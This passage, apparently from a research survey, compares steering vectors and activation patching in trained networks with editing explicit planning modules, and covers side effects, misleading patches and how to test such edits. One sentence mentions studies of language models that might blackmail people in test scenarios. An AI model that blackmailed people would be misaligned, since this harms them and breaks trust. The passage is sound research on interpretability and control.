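Vectors worked better when the differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the trait formed separate clusters. Someone who plans to edit a route or a rhyme can check both beforehand. If the differences between "left" and "right" runs point in very different directions, their average probably doesn't represent a plan to go right.

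### Editing compared with asking

Users can also ask a language model for the desired behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the original instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a response that ignored the instruction scored zero even if it was fluent and full of the concept.

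The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three methods | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
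| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. With every steering method, stronger edits made the model worse at following instructions.

Some of the low scores came from poor choices of what to edit. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and name the sparse-autoencoder features, and their improved method scored close to one of the fine-tuning baselines. It still scored below prompting, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

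Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found much the same ranking in a broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which tested 23 methods with 15 measures, including mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of those also did more damage on the combined measure of side effects. The damage could also grow without any gain in success. In one Gemma model, a difference-of-averages vector raised the concept rating by 0.31 points in English and by about the same in four other languages, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 points in English to 0.58 in the others.

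To be a useful way of making a couplet end in "green", an edit has to work better than asking the model for that ending. Asking can't replace an edit as evidence of planning, because a model could follow the request without planning. The maze and Sokoban networks can't take requests, so this comparison isn't possible for them.

### Activations the network has never produced

Off-distribution activations are a risk because the later layers were not trained on them. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model of steering that normal activations lie on or near a curved surface, and that the further an edit pushes them off it, the less reliably the rest of the network can use them. The drop in success at high strength in the Sokoban experiments is consistent with this assumption.

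*How Far Can You Steer?* measured the damage in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It steered seven behaviours up and down in each model, giving 56 combinations, at strengths chosen to keep the estimated drop in scores on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, still rose by 6.6% on average on ordinary text. It tended to rise more when the edit was larger relative to normal activations, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This doesn't prove that pushing activations outside their normal range causes the damage, because larger edits could do more harm for other reasons.

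Comparing two routes to the same target gives more direct evidence. If a model's activations for the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes inside the circle, and its midpoint is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight paths with paths that follow the surface formed by normal activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Following the surface moved the answers smoothly from one concept to the next, while the straight path produced patterns of answers far from any the model normally gives.

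A high success rate does not rule this problem out. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them produced activations measurably different from normal ones, although such methods often change behaviour as intended. Experimenters therefore have to check the activations themselves. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, does this with the Mahalanobis distance:

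D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the edited activation, μ is the average of normal activations, and Σ describes how they vary together. A change counts for more in a direction where normal activations hardly vary. The library flags distances D above 2 by default, but a sensible threshold depends on the number of activations. If 1,000 activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, a typical unedited set has a distance of about 32. It is safer to measure D on fresh unedited runs and check whether edited runs fall outside the range of those values.

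The library then labels a flagged activation harmful if patching it in substantially changes the output. That rule is of little use for a plan edit, which is supposed to do that. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It builds cases in which we know which interventions succeed by the wrong mechanism, then scores detection methods on them.

### One direction, many behaviours

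A network can represent more features than it has activations if the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. An edit along one direction then also shifts the activations slightly along the others. The Sokoban probes had this problem on a small scale, since adding the vector for "right" could also raise the score for "up".

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how far such effects spread. They listed 67 behaviours, such as being concise and refusing harmful requests, and steered three language models towards or away from each behaviour they could reliably control. They used 96 prompts and five steering strengths, all low enough to keep the text coherent. Another model then scored each response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

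Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. These changes were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. The side effects therefore came from the chosen directions, not from disturbing the network in general. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse.

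Overlap between directions explained the side effects poorly. Overlap is symmetric, so it predicts that A's effect on B should have the same sign as B's effect on A. But in 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the signs were opposite. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align, explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. What later layers do with the edit evidently matters a great deal. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found similar entanglement between safety-related behaviours and offers superposition only as a hypothesis.

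Ong and colleagues had more success by estimating how an edit's effects would spread through the network. Using only runs without the edit, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the large side effects they flagged. These predictions could help an experimenter decide which unrelated behaviours to test first, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the tests.

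### Unedited copies and later layers that compensate

If a network holds several copies of a plan, the unedited copies may outweigh an edited one. Suppose three copies each have the value −1 for "left", and the network adds them up and goes right if the total is positive. Changing one copy to +1 gives a total of −1, so the network still goes left. Setting that copy to +3 would make the network go right, but the value would be three times its normal size and would contradict the other two. Changing all three to +1 avoids both problems. In the maze network, editing all eleven cheese-tracking channels worked slightly better than making a much larger change to one.

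Contradictory copies of a plan can also make an edit look more complete than it is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites studies in which researchers changed a fact stored in a language model, but other facts that follow from it often didn't change to match. An edit to a plan could fail in the same way if the next action depends on one copy and a later decision depends on another.

Later layers can also compensate for an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this with a small model in which an input u passes through a component x, which normally equals u, and a later component f adds to the result:

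y = x + f(x, u)

Suppose a network's output is x + f, where x normally equals u, and f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise. Setting x to 0 then leaves the output unchanged, because f replaces the missing value. If u = 3, for example, the output goes from 3 + 0 to 0 + 3.

A network can compensate for an ablation without any part of it detecting the damage. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a task in which a model completes a sentence with one of the names mentioned earlier. Some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and later heads partly suppress what the earlier ones copied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copying heads give the right name a lead of 4 and the suppressing heads take away 1.5, leaving 2.5. If the suppressing heads still took away 1.5 after the copying heads were removed, the lead would fall to −1.5. But they then have nothing to suppress, so the lead falls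 only to 0. In the real model, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation after the researchers ablated three copying heads. Some of the rest came from heads that contributed little in normal runs and became active after the ablation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that compensation was usually incomplete, differed a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot. These studies removed components and did not write in new plans, so we don't yet know how strongly networks compensate for a plan edit. When an edit has a weak effect, whether because of compensation or an unedited copy, experimenters are tempted to make the edit stronger, which makes off-distribution activations more likely.

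### The dispute over misleading patches

An edit can also work by opening a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In the cart example, patching along (0, 1, 1) made the cart turn right, though that direction plays no part in its normal choices. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, gives the general form:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The disconnected direction differs between the two runs but has no effect on the output. The dormant direction could affect the output but has the same value in both runs. If the runs differ by δ along the disconnected direction, patching along v adds

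(δ/2)(v_disconnected + v_dormant)

to the activations. A probe along v would detect the difference between the runs, and patching along v would change the behaviour, so v would pass both of the usual tests.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of a dormant pathway in the name-completion task. They used optimisation to search one MLP layer for a direction that would change the model's answer when patched. The direction they found seemed to record the order of the names, even though earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that a dormant pathway would also explain why other researchers could replace a fact with a small change to one layer's weights, even if the fact didn't seem to be stored in that layer.

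In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

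A small example shows why the definition is hard to settle. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, which both equal some value x, and the next layer computes a − b, which is zero for every x. Patching a alone from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1 changes the output to 1 − (−1) = 2. One could say that the network uses both activations and their effects cancel, or that a + b is disconnected, a − b is dormant, and the patch mixes the two. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are algebraically equivalent but think the first is usually implausible, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network would then have to contain such a cancelling pair.

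Neither side claims that patching directions is useless. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that did record the order of the names. It lies in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They confirmed the direction's role with further experiments, and they consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

For plan edits, the risk is greatest when someone finds a direction by searching for whatever changes the behaviour. A successful search is weaker evidence when the search is more flexible. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a result that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. An experimenter can check a patched direction by removing the part that the next layer ignores and patching again. In the cart, removing h₂ from (0, 1, 1) leaves only h₃, which is zero in both runs, so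 the patch stops working. Removing h₂ from (1, 1, 0) leaves h₁, and the patch still works.

Whichever side is right about the definition, a change in behaviour alone does not show that an edit acted through the plan. An edit that acts through a dormant pathway might still be useful for controlling the network, but we would have no reason to expect the network to work out the rest of the new plan.

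### How to test a plan edit

An experimenter needs separate sets of cases for computing the edit, choosing its layer and strength, and measuring its success. The success criterion should name the exact outcome the edit is meant to produce, and the results should include the number of cases that moved away from that outcome.

*How Far Can You Steer?* shows that side effects also need to be tested on new cases. The average behavioural gain was almost identical on the cases used for selection and on new ones (0.125 and 0.124), but edits were less reliable at staying within a limit on lost capability. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 edits kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new cases. With a limit of 1 point, no edit qualified in 32 of the 56 combinations, and only 9 of the remaining 24 passed again on new cases. Small samples may explain some of these failures, according to the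 paper.

Researchers usually compare an edit with a random direction of equal size. This control can be too easy to beat, because it may disrupt the network less than the vector under test. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead scaled each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. They tested a vector meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes. It beat all 320 random directions, but failed a stricter comparison with 320 vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping the "positive" and "negative" labels within each pair.

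The random swaps in the stricter control leave some of the original direction in place, and the four control vectors that beat the real one all had cosine similarities with it above 0.8. A vector that fails this control may therefore still be right, although passing only the easier control is weak evidence for it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the controls are to the vector under test.

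The experimenter should test the edit at strengths from zero to well past the most successful setting, including negative values if anyone might use them. At each strength, they should record success, side effects and how far the activations are from normal. If harm must stay below a limit, the best setting may be weaker than the one with the highest success rate.

Researchers should test an edit on unrelated skills, including some that played no part in choosing its strength. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, edits chosen to preserve scores on three benchmarks lowered scores on school-level mathematics problems by 10.2 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 drops were clear on their own, partly because each test had just 64 questions. People should also read the output. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering could make text incoherent in ways that tests of knowledge and fluency did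 not predict. Rare harms are easy to miss in small samples. If none appears in 30 runs, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

**The rest of the plan should adapt to the edit.** Before the test, the experimenter should list what ought to change and what ought not to. If an edit sends one box to a new target, the agent should approach that box differently but keep the other boxes' routes unless they are now in the way. The best comparison is with normal runs in which the network chose the same plan by itself. If the agent reaches the same outcome in the edited runs but prepares for it less well, the edit has probably forced an action or changed only part of the plan. Applying the edit only once makes the test stricter, as in Sokoban.

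### A harmful edit with 90% success

Suppose a warehouse robot usually delivers parcels to bay A, and an engineer wants to send it to bay B by editing its plan. The engineer averages the activations from past trips to each bay, subtracts the bay A average from the bay B average, and adds the difference to the robot's activations before each trip. All the numbers in this example are invented, but assume that each percentage is measured over many new trips.

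| Strength α | Reaches bay B | Reaches bay B, random direction | Stops for a person in its path | Stops for a person, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 4% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 | 79% | 5% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 6% | 69% | 98% |
| 4 | 61% | 9% | 7% | 90% |

Judged only by the second and third columns, α = 2 is the best choice. The edit works 90% of the time, compared with 4% without it and 6% for a random direction. It also seems to change the whole plan. Bay B has a low door, and the edited robot lowers its mast in time on 88% of trips there, close to the 91% on ordinary trips to B. In an empty warehouse, the edited robot drives as well as before.

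The fault appears only when someone is in the way. The route to A crosses a busy walkway and the route to B doesn't, so the average difference between the two sets of trips includes "no person ahead". When someone is ahead, the robot's signal for a person normally averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the robot stops if the signal is above 0.5. Each unit of α lowers the signal by 0.2. At α = 2 it averages 0.6, so about 31% of the time it falls below 0.5 and the robot doesn't stop.

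If a person is in the way on 50 of every 1,000 trips, the edited robot fails to stop about 15 times, compared with less than once before the edit. These failures don't necessarily lower the success rate, because a robot that drives at someone and then reaches bay B counts as a success. A trial of 100 trips would include only about five with a person in the way and one or two failures to stop, which nobody would notice unless they were recording them. Lowering the strength of the edit isn't enough to fix this, since at α = 1 the robot still fails to stop for 7% of people.

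The engineer could recompute the vector from trips matched for whether anyone was in the way, so that "no person ahead" cancels out of the average. The engineer would then need to rerun all the tests with the new vector, including trips with people in the robot's path, because later layers could still produce the same fault from it.

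## How these edits compare with changing an explicit planning module

The engineer had to edit the warehouse robot's activations to redirect it. A robot can instead get its route from an *explicit module*, a separate component with a designed interface for the goal or plan. The engineer can then change the destination by replacing "A" with "B" in a labelled input.

### What counts as an explicit module

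A route-finding program is a simple example of an explicit planning module. It takes a map, a starting square and a target square, and returns a list of squares to cross. A programmer wrote the search procedure, so every input has a known meaning.

MuZero, a game-playing system from 2020, combines a designed search with learned parts. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with the true rules of the game, but MuZero learns to predict what its moves will do. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three learned functions:

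- The *representation function* h turns the current position s into a list of numbers, z = h(s).
- The *dynamics function* g takes z and a possible action a, and predicts the next list of numbers and the reward: (z′, u) = g(z, a).
- The *prediction function* f estimates how good z is and gives each action a probability π(a|z), called the *policy prior*.

The search uses these functions to simulate many sequences of moves. At each simulated position, it tries the action with the highest value of

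Q(z, a) + c · π(a|z) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a))

Here Q is the current estimate of the action's value, N(z) is the number of times the search has tried an action from z, N(z, a) is how many of those times it tried a, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours actions with a high policy prior that the search has rarely tried. MuZero then chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each action.

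This interface is only partly explicit. Someone can forbid a move by deleting it from the list of actions. Setting the move's policy prior to zero may not be enough, because the search could still choose it if its Q is high. But to forbid a square of the board, they would have to know which values of z mean that the agent is on that square, and nobody has labelled those values. They would need something like a probe, just as they would for a network with no search.

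In a language-model agent, the plan can be ordinary text. The model writes a list of steps, and an executor, often the same model running in a loop, carries it out one action at a time. Anyone can read and edit the plan, but the executor is a trained network.

### Forbidding squares in a search program

Suppose a map has two routes from S to G, a short one (S–a–b–G) and a long one (S–c–d–e–f–G). *Breadth-first search* visits every square one step from S, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches G. To forbid a square, the programmer removes it from the map.

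| Forbidden squares | Squares visited, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | S; a, c; b, d; G | S–a–b–G |
| b | S; a, c; d; e; f; G | S–c–d–e–f–G |
| b and e | S; a, c; d | No route exists |

The program never visits a forbidden square and builds its route only from squares it has visited, so its route can't contain a forbidden one. If it runs out of squares to visit before reaching G, it has visited every square that permitted moves can reach, so no permitted route to G exists. Unless the program has a bug, both guarantees hold on every map, including maps nobody has tested.

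The same reasoning works for any planning problem with known rules. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use a standard definition. A planning task has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, some goal states and a function γ(s, a), which gives the state that follows from taking action a in state s. If the action is impossible there, γ(s, a) is undefined. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the last state is a goal. To forbid a set of states F, a programmer can replace γ with

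γ_F(s, a) = γ(s, a) if that state is outside F, and undefined otherwise

Any plan that is valid under γ_F stays out of F, provided the starting state is outside F too.

Guaranteeing that the planner will detect when no plan exists can take a lot of computation. In Sokoban, a state includes the positions of the agent and all the boxes. An 8-by-8 board with four boxes has at most about 38 million states, which a computer can search exhaustively. A 16-by-16 board with four boxes has up to 44 billion, and every extra box multiplies the number. If the planner has to stop early without finding a route, one may still exist. But any route it returns still avoids the forbidden squares.

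### The same change with "never" vectors

Bush and colleagues closed off a route in their Sokoban agent by adding the "never" vector to the squares on that route. This resembles adding a penalty for crossing a square more than deleting the square from the map. Suppose each move in the example adds 1 to a route's total and crossing b adds an extra 10. The short route then totals 13 and the long one 5, so a search for the lowest total takes the long one. If e is closed, the search goes through b. A programmer who sets the penalty can work out when this will happen, but nobody knows when other activations will outweigh a "never" vector, and the answer may differ from square to square.

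The agent's best success rate was 98.8%, in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Even if that rate held on new levels, the chance of getting through 200 independent levels without a failure would be only about 9% (0.988²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09). The network also outputs an action at every step whether or not the edit has worked, and it has no output that means "the edit failed" or "no permitted route exists". Every test level had a permitted route, so the results don't show what the agent does when all its routes are marked "never".

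An operator could add a check outside the network that blocks any step onto a forbidden square. This would guarantee that the agent avoids the square, but the check is itself an explicit component. If the agent's plan still led through the square, the agent might also stand in front of it indefinitely.

### When the module's model is wrong

The search program's guarantee covers only the route it returns. If its map is wrong, a route that avoids b on the map may cross b in the world. This is a particular risk when the module learns its own model, as MuZero does.

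He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the true rewards. The predictions were very accurate for short series but got worse for longer ones, even though the longest had only ten actions. They were also worse for series of actions the agent was unlikely to choose, which its training data would rarely have included.

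This matters for anyone who changes the plan, because forbidding the usual route sends the search towards unusual ones, where the learned model is likely to be least accurate. He and colleagues removed the policy prior, so that the search no longer favoured familiar actions, although they didn't forbid any routes. They also replaced MuZero's value estimates with random simulated play. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. Changing an explicit module can therefore push its learned components off-distribution, as strong steering vectors do.

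### Information that leaks around the interface

A designed interface may also carry information beyond what its labels describe. Researchers have studied this in *concept bottleneck models*. In these models, one network predicts human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and another uses them to predict an answer, such as the species. As *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains, an expert can correct a wrong concept by hand, which should improve the answer.

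The correction may not work as intended if the concept values also carry other information. This is called *leakage*, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) describes as predictive signals bypassing the bottleneck. Suppose a vision network gives every square of a map a number from 0 (free) to 1 (blocked), and a second network uses the numbers to choose a route. If the two networks train together, they may come to use 0.7 for blocked squares near the target and 0.9 for blocked squares elsewhere. Someone who writes 0.9 to mark a square near the target as blocked would then also unknowingly signal that the target is far away.

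A hand-written search program that treats every value above 0.5 as blocked would ignore the difference. *Hard* concept bottlenecks similarly round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc limit on information. But rounding can reduce accuracy. In the experiments of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), hard models started with far lower accuracy than models trained with a penalty on extra information. They also improved more slowly when the researchers corrected only a few concepts, and reached high accuracy only after many corrections.

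Leakage doesn't always make corrections fail. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that several models designed to allow leakage respond to corrections at least as well as other models. It argues that this is possible if each concept has a well-defined location in the model's activations and the correction leaves the leaked information intact. The map example fails the second condition because replacing a square's number with 0.9 also erases the information the original number carried about the target.

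### Executors that don't follow the plan

When the executor is a language model, a correct plan may have little influence on what it does. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans for tasks such as browsing websites and repairing software, then passed each plan to a general-purpose executor. They counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out its steps in order, even with other actions in between. Agents followed 12% to 68% of the plans, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

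Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. In one set of web tasks, the model Qwen3.6 followed 59% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with more than ten.

Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce the plan's structure: a program decides which step comes next, and the model only carries it out. Success rose from 48% to 92% on a set of simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on a set of software repairs. Some of the gain on household tasks may come from extra attempts, since the best executor there tried several plans and kept the most promising result. The executors also don't control what the model does within a step.

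Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested the effect of changing the plan an agent is given. They used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software and gives it a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change. Across 21,120 runs with four models, they compared this plan with versions that had phases removed, added or reordered, and with no plan.

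The models often followed a default workflow instead of the written plan. Without any plan, the coding model Devstral-small went through the four phases in the standard order in most runs. When the plan put changing the code before reproducing the bug, it still reproduced the bug first. When the researchers removed only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still included it in some runs, though less consistently than with no plan. So editing the plan had some effect, but the models also relied on a workflow learned in training, which the written plan didn't control.

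Some edits had much larger side effects than their wording suggested. Adding a final step to summarise the changes hardly affected three of the models, but with it DeepSeek-R1 produced faulty tool calls in 413 of 497 tasks. Removing a phase from the plan could also be worse than having no plan. Repeating the standard plan every five steps, however, reduced violations and improved success. Bush and colleagues used the same tactic inside a network by reapplying their "never" vectors at every step.

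### Editing the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and experimenters can edit that text too. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of models playing four-in-a-row, a game similar to noughts and crosses on a larger board. The models wrote about possible moves, the opponent's replies and what might follow. The researchers deleted parts of this reasoning and had three models choose their moves again.

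| Text removed from the reasoning | Turns in which the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 0% to 1.2% |

The analysis of the chosen move clearly matters, but mostly the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences. Restoring only those paragraphs brought the rate of changed moves down to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the paragraphs that looked further ahead lowered it by less than another 2.2 percentage points. The models wrote down long plans but chose their moves mostly from the first step, so rewriting the later steps would probably have changed little.

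Changing one statement in an agent's written reasoning may not change its action if other text still supports the old one. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two agents whose next command depended on whether a file was locked. After an agent had written its plan, the researchers changed what its reasoning said about the file. In one of the two models, this raised the log-probability of the command to move the file by 4.2 (about a 67-fold increase in probability), but the agent still didn't choose it. Across both models, the edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one case. In one example, the edited text said that the file was unlocked, but a later line still said not to touch it. Written reasoning, like activations, can therefore represent the same decision in several places.

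The effect of an edit also depends on who wrote the new text. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited models' reasoning in scenarios where the models might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten replacement sentences had little effect, and the models often ignored them or soon overrode them. Replacements that the model generated itself had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Similarly, patching in activations from a real run works better than setting them by hand.

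### Text and activations in the same model

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing an explicit edit with an internal one. The researchers studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a grid world where the model has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In some tests, they stopped the model's reasoning partway, added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, and made it choose a move immediately. In others, they edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning.

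| Edit | How often the model chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Sentence recommending the second-choice move | 62.5% to 100% |
| Steering vector | 3.6% |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| Activations from another run, a few directions only | 0% |
| Activations from another run, all directions, best layer | 20.8% |

The sentence worked least often when the model already gave its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. The steering vector did no better than chance, even though a probe could predict from the same activations how settled the model's choice was.

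The experimental setup gave the text edits an advantage. The activation edits covered at most 12 tokens, and the model could still attend to the rest of its reasoning, which supported the old move. The model also had to answer immediately after the added sentence, so it couldn't reconsider the way the models in *Thought Branches* did. And the reasoning text isn't a separate module, because the same network writes and uses it. The result shows that this model was easier to redirect through its text, but not that editing a separate planner would have worked better than an internal edit.

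### Comparing the two approaches

None of these studies makes the same change both in a network's internal plan and in a separate planner, so any overall comparison has to combine results from different tasks.

| | Search program with a correct map | Written plan with a language-model executor | Edit inside a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliability** | Every returned route obeys the change | Varies with the model, the task and the length of the plan | High in some Sokoban levels, no better than chance for some other edits |
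| **Specificity** | Changes only the chosen input | Other lines may still support the old plan | May change unrelated behaviour that shares the same activations |
| **Side effects** | Longer routes and more computing | Can disrupt tool use or remove a useful step | Can reduce skill or garble output |
| **Detection of failure** | Reports that no route exists, if it has time to finish | Usually none, unless a separate program checks the plan | None built in |
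| **Effort for a new model** | Connect the planner to a new executor and test whether it follows the route | Rewrite the text and test whether the model follows it | Find the right place, direction and strength again |

Language-model agents are especially poor at recognising impossible tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution, and checked every answer against formal rules that the models couldn't see. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model had to write the whole plan in advance, but the agents recognised the impossible ones in under 10% of attempts. A planner that uses the same formal rules can prove that a task has no solution.

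A search program is better than activation edits for enforcing a fixed rule such as "never enter this square", if its map is accurate and the executor reliably follows its routes. A written plan is much easier to change than activations, but changing it gives no stronger guarantee about behavior unless something makes the system follow the plan.

### Why internal edits are still useful

Changing an explicit planning module is possible only in systems that have one, and many trained networks don't. Adding a planner means building an interface and making sure the network acts on the planner's output. It may also make the system less skilled. Bush and colleagues note that in Sokoban, agents like theirs outperform MuZero and other systems with an explicit model. Retargeting the network's own search, as Wentworth proposed, would make a separate planner unnecessary if it worked.

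Internal methods can also reveal plans that no interface shows. Okcu and colleagues looked at 753 decisions in which the model's reasoning explicitly stated its choice of move. By making the model answer early, they found that it had settled on a move before stating it in 99.87% of cases, typically 523 tokens earlier. This evidence comes from forced answers, not activations, but it shows that written reasoning can reveal a decision well after the model has made it. Reading and editing the activations could help show where the model holds the earlier decision and whether that decision affects what the model does.

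This could make a system with an explicit planner safer too. If the planner returns the long route while a probe on the executor's activations indicates the short one, the operator has a reason to stop the system before it moves. Editing the executor's internal plan would then test whether what the probe found affects behaviour.

### A fair test

Sokoban would suit a direct comparison, because researchers know where to edit the agent's plan and can write a search program that uses the true rules. They could mark forbidden squares in several hundred new levels, including some that an exhaustive search has shown to be impossible without crossing those squares. Then they could compare four systems:

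- a trained agent with "never" vectors on the forbidden squares
- a search program that passes its route to a trained executor
- the same arrangement, but with a learned model in place of the true rules
- the trained agent with no edit, but with the forbidden squares drawn as walls in its input.

Drawing walls corresponds to moving the real cheese in the maze, which worked better than any internal edit. If drawing walls also worked best for this task, the task would need neither an internal edit nor a separate planner.

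The systems should solve about the same share of levels before any squares are forbidden. The edited agent also needs the usual random-vector control and separate levels for tuning. Experimenters should count how often each system enters a forbidden square, solves the level, and correctly or wrongly reports that the level can't be solved. They could train a probe to predict when the edit won't work, which would give the edited agent a way to report failure. They should also record how much work it takes to repeat each method with a second trained network.

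For the systems with a planner, the researchers should record separately whether the planned route crossed a forbidden square and whether the executor left the route. If the planned routes always avoided forbidden squares but the executor entered them as often as the edited agent did, the planner's guarantee would not have made the system any better at avoiding them.
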